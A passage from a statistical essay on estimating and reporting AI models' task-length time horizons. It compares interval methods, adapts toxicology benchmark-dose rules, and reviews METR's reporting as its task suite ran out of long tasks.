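Gleser and Hwang's theorem also applies to Bayesian intervals. With priors like these, the interval is always finite, so it can't guarantee 95% coverage for every possible horizon. If the priors are right, it has a 95% probability of containing the true horizon. This is useful when there is good reason for the priors, such as a well-established trend, and readers can see which limit depends on them.

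### Coverage in simulated dose-response studies

Toxicologists have the same problem with the median lethal dose, the dose that kills half the animals, because they also fit a logistic curve and divide its intercept by its slope. In *On the Accuracy of Fieller Intervals for Binary Response Data*, Sitter and Wu (1993) compared the delta and Fieller intervals in theory and in simulation and found Fieller's generally superior. Earlier, smaller simulations had suggested that the two had similar coverage.

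Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Penalized Fieller's Confidence Interval for the Ratio of Bivariate Normal Means*, tested how confidence intervals for a ratio perform as the denominator gets harder to distinguish from zero. They simulated 10,000 data sets of 20 observations for each setting. Their method modifies Fieller's by pushing the denominator away from zero, so the interval is always finite. The first column below gives the chance that a 5% test detects that the denominator isn't zero. The coverage figures are for 95% intervals with normal data.

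| Chance of detecting the denominator | Delta coverage | Fieller coverage | Fieller intervals without limits | Penalized Fieller coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 93.6% | 94.9% | 0.9% | 95.7% |
| 90% | 92.9% | 95.1% | 9.9% | 96.6% |
| 80% | 92.1% | 95.2% | 20.5% | 97.1% |
| 60% | 90.8% | 95.3% | 40.3% | 96.2% |
| 20% | 84.1% | 95.0% | 80.0% | 83.7% |

If the true slope in the example test equals its estimate, the corresponding chance is about 88%, between the second and third rows. With all five longest tasks solved, it is about 53%. The delta method's interval contains the true ratio 92 or 93% of the time, and in every row shown, nearly all of its misses occurred because the true ratio was above the upper limit. In a capability evaluation, an evaluator relying on that limit would then underestimate how capable the model might be.

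The last row illustrates the impossibility theorem. Fieller's method keeps its 95% coverage by returning an unlimited interval four times in five, while coverage falls to about 84% for both methods that always give finite intervals.

These results come from ordinary averages, where Fieller's method is exact. With success-or-failure data it is only approximate. Wang and colleagues also ran simulations based on three real dose-response data sets:

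| Data set | Slope ÷ standard error | Delta coverage | Fieller coverage | Fieller intervals without limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hewlett data, 9 doses | 8.4 | 93.9% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Pain relief in labour, 5 doses, 50 patients | 3.5 | 90.8% | 97.4% | 14.5% |
| Beetles and insecticide, 6 doses | 3.0 | 98.5% | 94.9% | 14.4% |

In the example test, the slope is 3.1 standard errors from zero, close to the values in the last two rows. The delta method's interval contains the true value too rarely in one of those rows and too often in the other, so its error is hard to predict from the slope alone. Wang and colleagues also tried a bootstrap, whose interval contained the true dose only 84.8% of the time in the labour study. Their bootstrap puts a symmetrical interval around the estimate, while METR's takes percentiles, so this result is weak evidence about METR's method.

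Wang and colleagues suggest that likelihood intervals may be more reliable when each dose has few subjects, or when the curve is extremely flat or steep. In *Fiducial Generalized Confidence Interval for Median Lethal Dose (LD50)*, E, Hannig and Iyer (2009) used small simulated experiments to compare the delta, Fieller and likelihood methods with a fiducial interval, which comes from a distribution much like a Bayesian posterior but without a prior. They simulated 1,000 data sets for each of 18 combinations, pairing six designs of five to nine doses with 6, 10 or 20 subjects per dose.

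With 20 subjects per dose, all four methods gave intervals that contained the true dose close to 95% of the time. With six per dose, the three older methods often gave no usable interval. In one design, 260 of the 1,000 data sets had at most one dose at which some subjects died and others survived, so the delta and Fieller formulas didn't apply. The fiducial interval contained the true dose in 249 of those 260 cases. Among the data sets where every method worked, Fieller's intervals contained the true dose more than 95% of the time, while the delta and likelihood intervals sometimes fell below 95%.

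E and colleagues recommend the fiducial interval, but two features of their comparison favour it. First, they scored an unlimited Fieller or likelihood interval as a miss, although "no upper limit" can be a correct answer. Second, the true median dose lay between the lowest and highest doses tested in all six designs, so they never simulated a median beyond the last dose, which corresponds to a model at the edge of its test. Since fiducial intervals are always finite, Gleser and Hwang's theorem gives a reason to doubt that their good coverage continues in that case.

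The study's reanalysis of two small data sets shows that a small change in the data can make the methods disagree. Both data sets have five animals at each of five doses (−2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 on a logarithmic scale), and they differ only by one death at the highest dose.

| Deaths at each dose | Estimate | Delta | Fieller | Likelihood | Fiducial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 | −0.61 | −1.7 to 0.4 | −3.4 to 0.8 | −2.6 to 0.5 | −2.6 to 0.6 |
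| 1, 3, 2, 4, 4 | −0.46 | −1.9 to 1.0 | No limits | −11.6 to 1.7 | −4.1 to 2.2 |

The estimate hardly moves. The delta interval gets about a third longer, while Fieller's expands to include every possible dose.

### Choosing a method

Profile likelihood is the best default for a small test with one attempt per task. If the suite has task families and repeated attempts, a bootstrap over families is better, provided that the evaluator counts the non-crossing draws properly. Fieller's method takes little effort to run as a check. If its upper limit is missing or far above the chosen method's, the shorter interval probably depends on something other than the results.

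| Method | What it assumes | Behaviour when hard tasks are few | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | The ratio is nearly linear in the intercept and slope | Always finite and symmetrical in doublings; upper limit often too low, and a better score can reduce the lower limit | Estimates well inside the test, with the slope many standard errors from zero |
| Fieller | Errors in the intercept and slope are normal | Upper limit rises steeply, then disappears | Quick check on any other interval |
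| Profile likelihood | The curve is correct, results are independent and the chi-squared cutoff is accurate | Upper limit can disappear; still works when the fitted slope is infinite | Small tests with one attempt per task |
| Bootstrap over families, tasks and attempts | The suite's tasks represent the tasks of interest, their lengths are right and the curve is correct | Lopsided; falsely finite if non-crossing draws are dropped | Suites with related tasks and repeated attempts |
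| Bayesian | The curve and the priors are correct | Finite with a suitable prior, which may supply most of the upper limit | When there is good evidence for the prior and its own interval appears beside the result |

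## Limiting how far the curve may be extended: rules from dose-response testing

Toxicologists fit the same kinds of curve as AI evaluators and must also make decisions about points where they have no data. Regulators have written rules for how far to trust a fitted curve at such points. To apply these rules to a capability test, evaluators can treat dose as task difficulty and response as failure. The median effective dose, at which half the animals respond, then corresponds to the 50% time horizon.

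Toxicologists, however, usually extend their curves downwards, to doses far smaller than any they tested, whereas evaluators of strong models extend theirs upwards, to tasks longer than any in the test. Underestimating a harmful dose is cautious because it leads to stricter limits on exposure, but underestimating a model's ability can make the model look safer than it is.

### The benchmark dose

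An animal experiment can't show that a dose is harmless. Even if none of 50 animals responds, the true response rate could be as high as 7%. Regulators therefore choose a small increase in response, called the benchmark response, and use the fitted curve to estimate the dose that causes it, called the benchmark dose (BMD). Its one-sided 95% lower confidence limit, the BMDL, is the usual starting point for setting a permitted exposure.

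For yes-or-no outcomes, a common benchmark response is an extra risk of 10%, where

extra risk = (P(d) − P(0)) / (1 − P(0))

P(d) is the response rate at dose d, and P(0) is the rate without exposure. In a capability test, P(0) is the lapse rate. Extra risk therefore reaches 50% at h, where the model would solve half the tasks if it never lapsed.

EPA's *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012), from the US Environmental Protection Agency, includes a short worked case:

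| Dose | Animals | Responded | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| 8 | 50 | 6 | 12% |
| 21 | 49 | 15 | 31% |
| 60 | 45 | 20 | 44% |

With a background rate of 2%, an extra risk of 10% means a response rate of 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 11.8%. This is almost exactly the rate at dose 8, so the benchmark dose should be close to 8. EPA fitted seven curves and rejected two for poor fit. Three of the others turned out to be the same curve, which left three candidates:

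| Curve | BMD | BMDL |
|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | 7.3 | 5.2 |
| Weibull (also gamma and multistage) | 9.2 | 6.9 |
| Log-probit | 6.4 | 1.7 |

The estimates are similar, but the lower limits differ by a factor of four. When the lower limits are close, EPA recommends the curve with the best AIC, a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters. When they differ more but the range is still reasonable, the analyst may use the lowest as a conservative choice. EPA considered a fourfold range wide enough to prefer the lowest limit here, 1.7, although it came from the log-probit curve, which had the worst AIC of the three.

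An evaluator making a safety judgement would have to reverse this rule and take the highest upper limit among the curves that fit. That can be harder to act on, because a time horizon has no maximum and its upper limit may not exist. A toxicologist always has a worst case, because a dose can't be lower than zero.

### Cut-offs for distant or imprecise estimates

EPA sometimes advises against using a fitted benchmark dose. If every dosed group responds at nearly the maximum rate, the benchmark dose could be just below the lowest dose or orders of magnitude lower. The estimate then depends entirely on the chosen curve, and in EPA's words "goodness-of-fit provides no help in selecting among the possibilities". The capability estimate for an AI model that solves nearly everything in a test depends on the chosen curve in the same way. EPA's preferred remedy is to collect data in the missing range.

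For less extreme cases, regulators use numerical cut-offs. EPA's *Model Recommendations and Decision Logic* lists the warnings in the agency's benchmark dose software. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) gives those of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA).

| Check | EPA's software | EFSA |
|---|---|---|
| BMD divided by BMDL | Warns above 5 | Recommends an alternative to the BMDL above 20 |
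| BMD below the lowest non-zero dose | Warns at a factor of 3 | Recommends an alternative at a factor of 10 |
| BMD above the highest dose | Warns | No numerical cut-off |
| Upper limit divided by BMDL | Warns if there is no upper limit | Recommends an alternative above 50 |

The software still classes a result with these warnings as viable. It also applies the factor of 3 to the BMDL, so the worked case's BMDL of 1.7 would trigger a warning, because the lowest dose was 8. *Benchmark Dose Model Recommendation/Selection Rules for Apical Endpoints*, hosted by the US National Institutes of Health, is stricter at the low end. It treats a BMD more than three times below the lowest dose as non-reportable, but one above the highest dose as viable. An evaluator needs the stricter treatment at the high end instead.

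These numbers are conventions. More and colleagues say that EFSA's cut-offs have no theoretical statistical basis and that nobody has tested them empirically. They treat the cut-offs as signs that experts should look at the result more closely.

On the example test, Fieller's method gives a 90% confidence interval of 6.0 to 320 hours for the 50% horizon, a confidence level that matches the regulators' one-sided 95% limits. The estimate of 17 hours is only 2.8 times the lower limit, so it easily passes the first check. However, that check uses only the lower side of the interval, where the estimate is more precise. The upper limit is 19 times the estimate, a ratio far above EPA's cut-off and just below EFSA's. The upper limit is also 53 times the lower limit, so the estimate narrowly fails EFSA's last check.

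The result of the distance check depends on where the evaluator measures from. The lowest dose in an animal study usually has about as many animals as the other doses, but the example test has only five tasks at its longest length. The proper equivalent of the lowest dose is therefore the upper end of the calibrated range, about 4 hours. The 17-hour estimate is barely beyond the longest task but is 4.2 times the upper end of the calibrated range, so it fails a cut-off of 3 and passes one of 10.

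The calibrated range of METR's Time Horizon 1.1 probably ends near 8 hours. The estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview are within a factor of 3 of that point, but their upper limits are about eight and seven times that value, respectively. An evaluator who checks only the estimates would miss how far the upper limits extend beyond the calibrated range.

### Checking the data before fitting a curve

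EFSA also recommends comparing every pair of dose groups with a one-sided significance test, which doesn't depend on any curve, and counting the distinct levels of response. Three levels (low, intermediate and high) are usually enough to describe the curve. With only two levels, the data may still support a benchmark dose if animals at several low doses respond like the unexposed animals. If every dosed group differs from the unexposed animals, the benchmark dose lies below the lowest dose tested, and the data provide little information about where.

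The example test has no unexposed group, but the 15-minute tasks can stand in for one. The model does significantly worse on 4-hour and 16-hour tasks than on 15-minute tasks (Fisher's exact test, 5% level). No other pair differs significantly. The results therefore distinguish only two levels of performance, and the 1-hour tasks could belong to either. That may be enough to estimate where the model starts to fail, as the 80% horizon does, but not to describe the rest of the curve.

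If the BMDL is unsuitable, EFSA's first alternative is the most likely benchmark dose. Its last resort is the older no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest tested dose without a significant adverse effect. More et al. advise against raising the benchmark response or adding an informative prior after seeing a wide interval.

Smaller studies find fewer significant effects, so they tend to give higher NOAELs. This well-known flaw also affects claims such as "the model can handle 4-hour tasks". In the example test, the equivalent of the NOAEL is 1 hour, the longest task length at which the success rate isn't significantly lower than on the 15-minute tasks. With a third as many tasks at each length and roughly the same success rates, none of the drops would be significant, and the equivalent of the NOAEL would rise to 16 hours. According to EPA, simulations and reanalyses of past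 studies found an average increase in response of about 5 to 20% at the NOAEL, though people often read it as a dose with no effect.

### Averaging over several curves

Instead of choosing one curve, an analyst can combine several. EFSA's preferred method, Bayesian model averaging, works as follows for yes-or-no data:

1. Start with eight curves and give each the same prior probability, unless there is a documented reason not to.
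2. Combine each curve's priors with the data to get a probability distribution for the benchmark dose.
3. Weight each curve by how probable it made the data, averaged over its priors.
4. Mix the eight distributions in proportion to these weights, and take the 5th and 95th percentiles of the mixture as the lower and upper limits.

Averaging several curves gives a wider interval when well-fitting curves disagree, which is an advantage over treating one curve as certain. EPA's 2012 guidance told analysts to select a single curve, but EPA's *Overview* of its software says the software has offered Bayesian averaging for yes-or-no data since 2018.

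More and colleagues note that averaging works well if at least one of the curves fits well. They check this by comparing the best curve with a "full model" that exactly matches the observed response at every tested dose. But the full model makes no predictions between or beyond the tested doses, so a curve can pass this comparison and still be badly wrong beyond those doses.

The four curves fitted earlier to the example test predict success rates of 3 to 17% on 256-hour tasks. Averaging them, with each curve weighted by how probable it makes the test results, gives about 12%. This is a rough version of the Bayesian method. A fifth curve that followed the logistic up to 16 hours and then dropped to zero would fit the results exactly as well as the logistic, so it would get the same weight and lower the average to about 9%. If the fifth curve instead stayed flat after 16 hours, the average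 would rise to about 21%. No result in the test favours either addition, so the average at 256 hours depends on which curves the analyst thought to include.

All eight curves on EFSA's list for yes-or-no data approach a 100% response at very high doses. Using them in a capability test would mean assuming that the model's failure rate approaches 100% as tasks get longer. That may well be true, but none of the curves can fit a model whose success rate levels off above zero.

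Informative priors can narrow the interval without fixing this problem. In one of EFSA's examples, the tested doses showed almost nothing about the rising part of the curve, and the upper limit under uninformative priors was more than 70 times the lower limit. Informative priors on the benchmark dose narrowed the interval, but could bias the estimate if they were centred on the wrong dose. *A new Bayesian framework for dose response modelling and benchmark dose determination* (Aerts, 2026) reports a small study with a similarly poor design, in which bootstrap intervals changed a lot with the number of resamples while the Bayesian intervals stayed stable. Stable intervals are easier to report, but they can be consistently wrong. In another case in the same paper, a prior built from several earlier studies improved the estimates. This result is more encouraging for evaluators, although earlier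 AI models may be a poor guide to a new one.

### Stopping the curve near the data

The three curves in EPA's worked case agree fairly well at an extra risk of 10%. Regulators may also need the dose at an extra risk of one in a million. Extended that far, the log-logistic curve gives a dose of about 0.00007, the Weibull 0.00009 and the log-probit 0.008. The highest dose is more than 100 times the lowest, and this by far least cautious estimate comes from the curve that had the most cautious BMDL.

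To avoid relying on any of these numbers, EPA analysts use the fitted curve to find a starting point near the low end of the data. Below that point, they switch to a default rule unless they have enough data to justify a model there.

For many cancers, the default is a straight line from the starting point down to the background rate. EPA illustrates the first step with a study of dibromochloromethane, a contaminant that caused liver tumours in mice. The tumour rates were 6 of 50, 10 of 49 and 19 of 50 at doses equivalent to 0, 2.83 and 5.67 mg per kg of human body weight per day. Two versions of the multistage curve gave benchmark doses of 1.88 and 2.91, but their BMDLs were nearly the same, at 1.20 and 1.25. Starting from 1.20, the line is

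extra risk = 0.10 × dose / 1.20

A daily dose of 0.001 mg per kg would then carry an extra risk of about 1 in 12,000. The line is meant as an upper bound on the risk, and the choice between the two curves hardly affects it.

For most other effects, regulators divide the starting point by uncertainty factors, which allow for differences between animals and humans, variation among people and gaps in the data. EPA (2015) explains in a written answer to a training question that regulators use these factors because the response at the starting point is generally not zero.

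Applying the straight-line rule to a capability test means treating success as the response and the inverse of task length as the dose. Long tasks are then low doses, and a straight line to zero means that the success rate halves each time task length doubles. In the example test, the fitted success rate at 4 hours is 72%, so the line gives 18% at 16 hours and 4.5% at 64 hours. But the model solved three of the five 16-hour tasks, and a model with a true success rate of 18% would solve at least three only about 4% of the time. At 64 hours, the four fitted curves predict 20 to 33%.

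The line fails as an upper bound because success curves for AI models tend to be shallow. On very long tasks, the logistic curve multiplies the success rate by about exp(−b) for each doubling of task length. This factor is more than one half whenever b is below ln 2, or about 0.69. The slope for the example test and both slopes that METR's analysis implies for Opus 4.6 are below 0.69.

An older rule, which Mantel and Bryan proposed in 1961, has the same problem. It extends a normal curve to low doses with a fixed slope of one standard deviation per tenfold change in dose, which they intended to be conservative. The normal curve fitted to the example test falls by only about 0.85 standard deviations per tenfold increase in task length, so their slope would understate the model's success on long tasks.

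A cautious line for capabilities would have to be flat. If longer tasks are no easier on average, an upper limit on the success rate at 4 hours also applies to every longer length. The model solved 14 of 20 tasks at 4 hours, which gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 86%. This limit is valid for 64-hour tasks, but it is too high to show that the model would usually fail them.

Uncertainty factors don't transfer directly either, because a factor that allows for the differences between mice and people doesn't account for the difference between 4-hour and 64-hour tasks. Evaluators could derive their own factors by comparing horizons extrapolated from earlier tests with those later measured on longer tests. They would need many such comparisons, preferably including models that had large jumps in ability as well as ones that followed the trend.

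### Where to place the doses

Study design affects the precision of a benchmark dose more than the choice of formula does. EPA summarizes a 1996 simulation study by Kavlock and colleagues that varied the number of doses, their spacing and the number of litters at each dose. The intervals around the benchmark dose were narrowest when two doses produced responses above the background rate and one of those responses was close to the benchmark response. With such a design, increasing the number of litters per dose from 10 to 20 had almost no benefit. The worst designs had only one dose with a response above background, and that response was far above the benchmark.

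Capability tests likewise need tasks near the success rate that the evaluator wants to report.

An evaluator who wants to estimate the whole curve, including its tail, also needs tasks beyond both of its bends. A logistic curve bends most sharply at success rates of about 79% and 21%, which are 1.32/b doublings either side of the 50% point. For the example test, the bends are at about 2.3 and 120 hours. Two of the tested lengths lie below the first bend, but none lies above the second, where tasks would take people more than three working weeks. One length beyond the second bend would show whether the success rate falls below 21%, and two would show whether it keeps falling as the formula predicts.

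The number of different task lengths matters too. EPA advises having at least as many dose groups as the curve has parameters. A two-parameter curve can pass exactly through any two observed rates, so a test with only two task lengths can't show that the formula is wrong. If the evaluator adds a lapse rate as a third parameter, a test with three lengths generally can't show it either.

### Where the analogy fails

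A toxicologist can weigh a dose, and every animal in a group receives nominally the same amount. Evaluators have to estimate a task's difficulty from how long it takes humans, and many of those times are themselves estimates. Even with perfect times, two 16-hour tasks can differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. The check on distance from the tested range works only if the analyst knows where the range ends. If the tasks at the end of the range are labeled 16 hours but typically take 6, an estimate of 17 hours is almost three times their actual length.

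Toxicologists can also usually test a higher dose easily, at least until the dose kills the animals. Low doses are harder because detecting rare effects would take enormous numbers of animals. AI evaluators have trouble at the high end, where somebody has to design each longer task, check that it works and pay people to attempt it. EPA can recommend more data as the ideal solution knowing that adding a dose group is a familiar experiment. For an AI test that lacks month-long tasks, the same advice could mean months of work, during which developers may release stronger models.

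Unlike a chemical, an AI model can be trained on a test's public tasks or on close imitations of them. Its success rate at the tested task lengths may then rise without a similar improvement on other work. Every rule above assumes that responses within the tested range reflect the same process that operates outside it. None of the rules can detect when this assumption fails, so evaluators also need private tasks.

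### Which rules to keep

| Rule in toxicology | Use in a capability evaluation |
|---|---|
| Choose a response level within the observed data | Keep. Report the 80% horizon if the results support it better than the 50% horizon. |
| Check that the data show at least three levels of response | Keep, using task lengths as the groups. |
| Be wary of estimates more than 3 or 10 times outside the tested doses | Keep the factor of 3, measure from the end of the calibrated range, and apply it to the upper limit as well. |
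| Be wary when the estimate is far above its lower limit | Reverse. Compare the upper limit with the estimate. |
| If well-fitting curves disagree, take the lowest limit | Reverse for safety judgements. Take the highest upper limit, or state that there is none. |
| Average over several curves | Keep within the calibrated range. Beyond it, show each curve's prediction separately. |
| Continue with a straight line to zero | Drop. Success rates can fall more slowly than the line. |
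| Divide by standard uncertainty factors | Drop until evaluators have their own record of extrapolation errors. |
| Place doses near the response of interest | Keep, and add tasks that the model mostly fails. |

The factor of 3 is a judgement, like the regulators' cut-offs. On the example test, it would allow estimates up to about 12 hours.

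## Choosing how to report the estimate

Under the factor-of-3 rule, an evaluator shouldn't publish 17 hours as an ordinary estimate for the example test, but they still have to publish something. The same 125 results could support a single number, an interval, a minimum, a level, a probability or a refusal to give any estimate, and readers can misunderstand each in a different way.

### Six sentences about one result

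The shortest report is a point estimate alone:

> The model has a 50% time horizon of 17 hours.

The model solved three of the five longest tasks and was not tested on anything longer, but a reader will probably assume that it failed about half of the tasks of the estimated length and most of the longer ones. The reader may also rank it above a model with a horizon of 14 hours, although one different outcome among those five tasks would have moved its estimate to 11 or 32 hours. When its own suite began to run short of hard tasks, METR warned that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

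The second option adds an interval, here from the profile likelihood:

> The model's 50% time horizon is 17 hours (95% interval: 5.3 to 1,400 hours).

Since 1,400 hours is 35 working weeks, some readers will conclude that the evaluator thinks the model might do most of a year's work, and others will dismiss the result as absurd. The upper limit means only that the results can't rule out a horizon that long if the curve is logistic. An evaluator with other reasons to favor a narrower range can state that range separately. METR did something similar for Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, when it published an upper limit of just over 20 hours but said it didn't think the limit reflected the model's real capabilities. Lowering the confidence level also makes the interval look more sensible. Fieller's 68% interval is 8 to 60 hours, but intervals at that level miss the true value about one time in three.

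A lower-bound report leaves out the upper limit altogether:

> The model's 50% time horizon is at least 6 hours (95% confidence).

Some readers will treat the 6 hours as an estimate and rank this model below one with an ordinary estimate of 10 hours. Evaluators also use "at least" in another sense, and may write "at least 16 hours" instead of "17 hours" when the point estimate lies beyond the longest tasks. That is an estimate cut off at the end of the test, with no confidence level, and the true horizon could easily be shorter. METR's "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview seems to be an example, because the lower limit of its interval was 8.5 hours. A lower-bound report should therefore either give a confidence level or explain that the number marks the end of the test.

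Suppose the evaluator instead uses four levels: under 1 hour, 1 to 4 hours, 4 to 16 hours, and over 16 hours.

> The model is at level 4 of 4 (over 16 hours).

Reporting only that the horizon is in the top level, above 16 hours, sounds more cautious than reporting "17 hours", but it hides how close the estimate is to the boundary. Under the three priors used earlier for the Bayesian intervals, the probability that the horizon exceeds 16 hours is 34%, 53% or 60%. If the top level began at 4 hours, where the calibrated range ends, the probability that the horizon is in it would be about 99% or higher under all three priors, but every stronger model would get the same level.

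A probability statement can address the question a reader cares about, such as whether the model can handle tasks that take a full working week:

> There is a 15% probability that the model's 50% time horizon exceeds 40 hours.

Readers may think that the test produced the 15%. Most of it was there before the model attempted a single task:

| Prior on the horizon | Probability of more than 40 hours before the test | After the test |
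|---|---|---|
| Centred on 2 hours, SD of 2 doublings | 1.5% | 6% |
| Centred on 8 hours, SD of 2 doublings | 12% | 15% |
| Centred on 2 hours, SD of 4 doublings | 14% | 26% |

The same results give a final probability of 6% or 26% depending on the prior, so the evaluator should publish the prior probability alongside the final one.

Finally, the evaluator can decline to give an estimate:

> This test cannot measure the model's 50% time horizon.

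That is a fair description of the upper end of the estimate, but readers may take it to mean that the evaluation failed, or that the model is far beyond anything in the test. It also leaves out two findings that the results support, that the horizon is probably longer than 4 hours and that the 80% horizon is about 2 hours, with an interval of 0.9 to 8 hours.

How much this imprecision matters depends on the question. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, for example, gives only a range of 8 minutes to 1 hour. The same group had earlier predicted that horizons for work without written reasoning could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The whole range is above 7 minutes, so the model had passed that threshold well ahead of schedule. But 30 minutes falls inside the range, so we can't tell whether the model had reached that too.

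### Highest obtainable scores, dilution and limit tests

Publishers of school tests face the same problem whenever a pupil answers everything correctly. Many set a highest obtainable score in advance and give it to every pupil whose estimated ability would be higher or infinite. This keeps scores finite but hides differences above the ceiling, so a pupil who reaches it two years in a row appears to have learned nothing in between.

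The alternative is to give a harder form of the test. In 1972, Julian Stanley of Johns Hopkins University began giving the mathematics section of the SAT, a college entrance exam, to gifted 12- and 13-year-olds. Many of these children scored at or near the top on tests for their own grade, but their SAT scores varied widely. Publishers can put easy and hard forms on one scale if the forms share some items or some pupils take both.

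Laboratories that measure drug concentrations in blood follow an international guideline, ICH M10, for readings above the calibrated range. The laboratory measures samples of known concentration and fits a calibration curve to them. The highest of these concentrations is the upper limit of quantification. If a patient's sample gives a reading above it, the laboratory dilutes the sample by a known factor, measures it again within the calibrated range and multiplies the result by that factor, rather than extending the curve. It must have shown that dilution works by diluting at least five samples of known high concentration and recovering their true value to within 15% on average. If too little of the sample remains to do this, the laboratory can report only that the concentration is above the limit, for example "> 500 ng/mL".

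Evaluators could bring a model's score back into the test's range by giving the model less time or forbidding it to write out its reasoning. But nobody knows what factor to multiply the result by afterwards, so evaluators can't correct for these restrictions the way a lab corrects for diluting a sample.

Toxicologists also report some results as "greater than" a value. Tests of acute toxicity in fish measure the median lethal concentration, which is the concentration that kills half the fish. If a substance seems fairly harmless, toxicologists can run a limit test under OECD Test Guideline 203, using at least seven fish and a single concentration, usually 100 mg per litre. If the true death rate at that concentration were one half or more, the chance that all seven would survive would be at most 0.5⁷, or 0.8%. If none dies, the laboratory can therefore report a median lethal concentration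 above 100 mg per litre with 99% confidence, without fitting a curve. This is precise enough for hazard classification because the usual classes for acute toxicity in water end at 100 mg per litre.

An evaluator could do the same with tasks. If a model solved seven out of seven unrelated 16-hour tasks, they could report a 50% horizon above 16 hours with 99% confidence, assuming only that the tasks are a fair sample and that longer tasks are no easier. In the example test, however, the model solved 17 of the 25 tasks that take 4 hours or more. A model whose horizon was below 4 hours would do that well at most 5.4% of the time, so without fitting a curve, even "at least 4 hours" falls just short of 95% confidence. The lower limit of 6 hours needs the logistic formula, but depends on it much less than the upper limit does.

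In toxicity testing, a result of "greater than 100 mg per litre" is reassuring, because a higher lethal concentration means a safer substance. But a safety judgement about an AI model depends on the upper limit of what it can do, which "at least 16 hours" leaves open.

### METR's wording as its suite ran out

METR changed its wording as models approached the limit of what Time Horizon 1.1 could measure. When it added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February 2026, it gave an ordinary estimate with an interval, although the interval's upper limit was several times the estimate. A month later, METR (2026) warned that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models solved more of the suite's tasks.

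In April, two critics argued on an online forum that the intervals were far too wide and that the chart concealed this. Its vertical axis ended below the upper limit for Opus 4.6, so readers could see only the lower limit of that model's interval. The critics thought that the model might be a year ahead of METR's trend line, and that readers couldn't tell from the chart whether it was.

A METR researcher replied that the intervals were large but not egregious. The intervals come mostly from uncertainty about the tasks, which all the models share, so differences between models are generally significant. The researcher agreed that the suite had too few long tasks and suggested that the real fix was probably a better way of presenting the uncertainty. METR's chart showed a number for Opus 4.6, but the researcher conceded that the model's "real" horizon was beyond what METR could accurately measure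 with the suite, which amounts to reporting it as "not measurable with this test."

The reply about shared uncertainty is right for comparisons between models, but it doesn't address the complaint about the chart. Someone who wants to know what Opus 4.6 can do needs the upper limit, and a bar that stops at the edge of the chart looks as if it ends there. An arrow at the top of the bar, with the upper limit printed beside it, would have prevented this misreading.

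On 8 May METR reported an estimate of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and still gave an interval. According to METR's update log, it also put a notice on the chart that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". The Decoder quotes METR's explanation that results in this range are "unstable and less meaningful" than results where the suite has more tasks. METR thought the suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best publicly known ones, but couldn't support precise comparisons or extrapolations.

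This clearly improved on an ordinary estimate, because the warning appeared on the chart, where people who never read the methods would see it. But the wording still gave a minimum of 16 hours alongside an interval that started at 8.5 hours. METR could have avoided the apparent contradiction by writing that the estimate was at or beyond the end of the suite, and that the true horizon might be as short as 8.5 hours.

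In June, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release but did not publish a time horizon. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to set an upper bound quickly. The model generally did better than the early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. METR (2026) reported that it was "not able to upper-bound the capabilities of Mythos 5 with these tasks" and that a bound from capability testing alone would require more hard tasks. It then based its judgement of the model partly on other evidence. The title of METR's November quarterly update, by Kinniment and colleagues, describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

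The June statement is the most useful of these reports for readers concerned with safety because it says explicitly that METR had no firm upper limit, which readers of "at least 16 hours" have to infer. But it gives no lower limit and no success rates for the 38 tasks, so it can't be compared with earlier results or added to a trend.

Reporting only a minimum also makes forecasts harder to check. In January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest 50% horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40. Taken at face value, "at least 16 hours" puts the outcome above the 20th percentile, but readers can't tell from it whether the median was too low.

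### Lower bounds in a trend

METR's chart plots each model's horizon against its release date, and many people use it to judge how fast AI is improving. The release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, as Nguyen and Fithian note, so the trend is a line through the finished estimates. How an evaluator handles a lower-bound report therefore directly affects the trend.

Suppose that a developer releases a model every four months, that horizons double with each release, and that the test can't measure beyond 16 hours:

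| Month of release | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True horizon (hours) | 1.5 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| Reported horizon (hours) | 1.5 | 3 | 6 | 12 | at least 16 | at least 16 | at least 16 |

If someone plots the last three models as points at 16 hours, the chart appears to level off. A straight line fitted to the seven points on a logarithmic scale gives a doubling time of 6.8 months instead of 4. It predicts 38 hours for the next model, whose true horizon would be 192 hours. The apparent plateau comes entirely from the test. METR rejects an S-shaped curve for its own trend because it has seen no evidence of slowing, but lower bounds plotted as points would look like such evidence.

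Leaving out the last three models works in this example only because the other four lie exactly on the line. Real estimates contain errors. A model with a true horizon of 14 hours stays in the data if it is estimated at 12 hours but is dropped if it is estimated at 18. The models that remain near the limit are therefore mostly ones whose horizons were underestimated, so the trend again looks slower than it is.

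Statisticians call a value censored when they know only that it lies above (or below) some limit. Censored regression, which the economist James Tobin introduced in 1958 for household spending, uses exactly that information. Let y be the base-2 logarithm of a model's estimated horizon, t its release date and m + ct the trend line, with estimates scattered around the line by a standard deviation σ. A model with an ordinary estimate adds the usual term to the log-likelihood:

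−(y − m − ct)² / (2σ²) − ln σ

A model reported as "at least L" instead adds the logarithm of the probability that its estimate would exceed L:

ln Φ((m + ct − L) / σ)

L is on the same logarithmic scale, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the line passes well below L at that date, this term is strongly negative and pulls the line up. If the line passes well above L, the term is almost zero and the model has hardly any influence, whereas a point at 16 hours would pull the line down.

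With σ fixed at half a doubling, the two treatments of the constructed data compare as follows:

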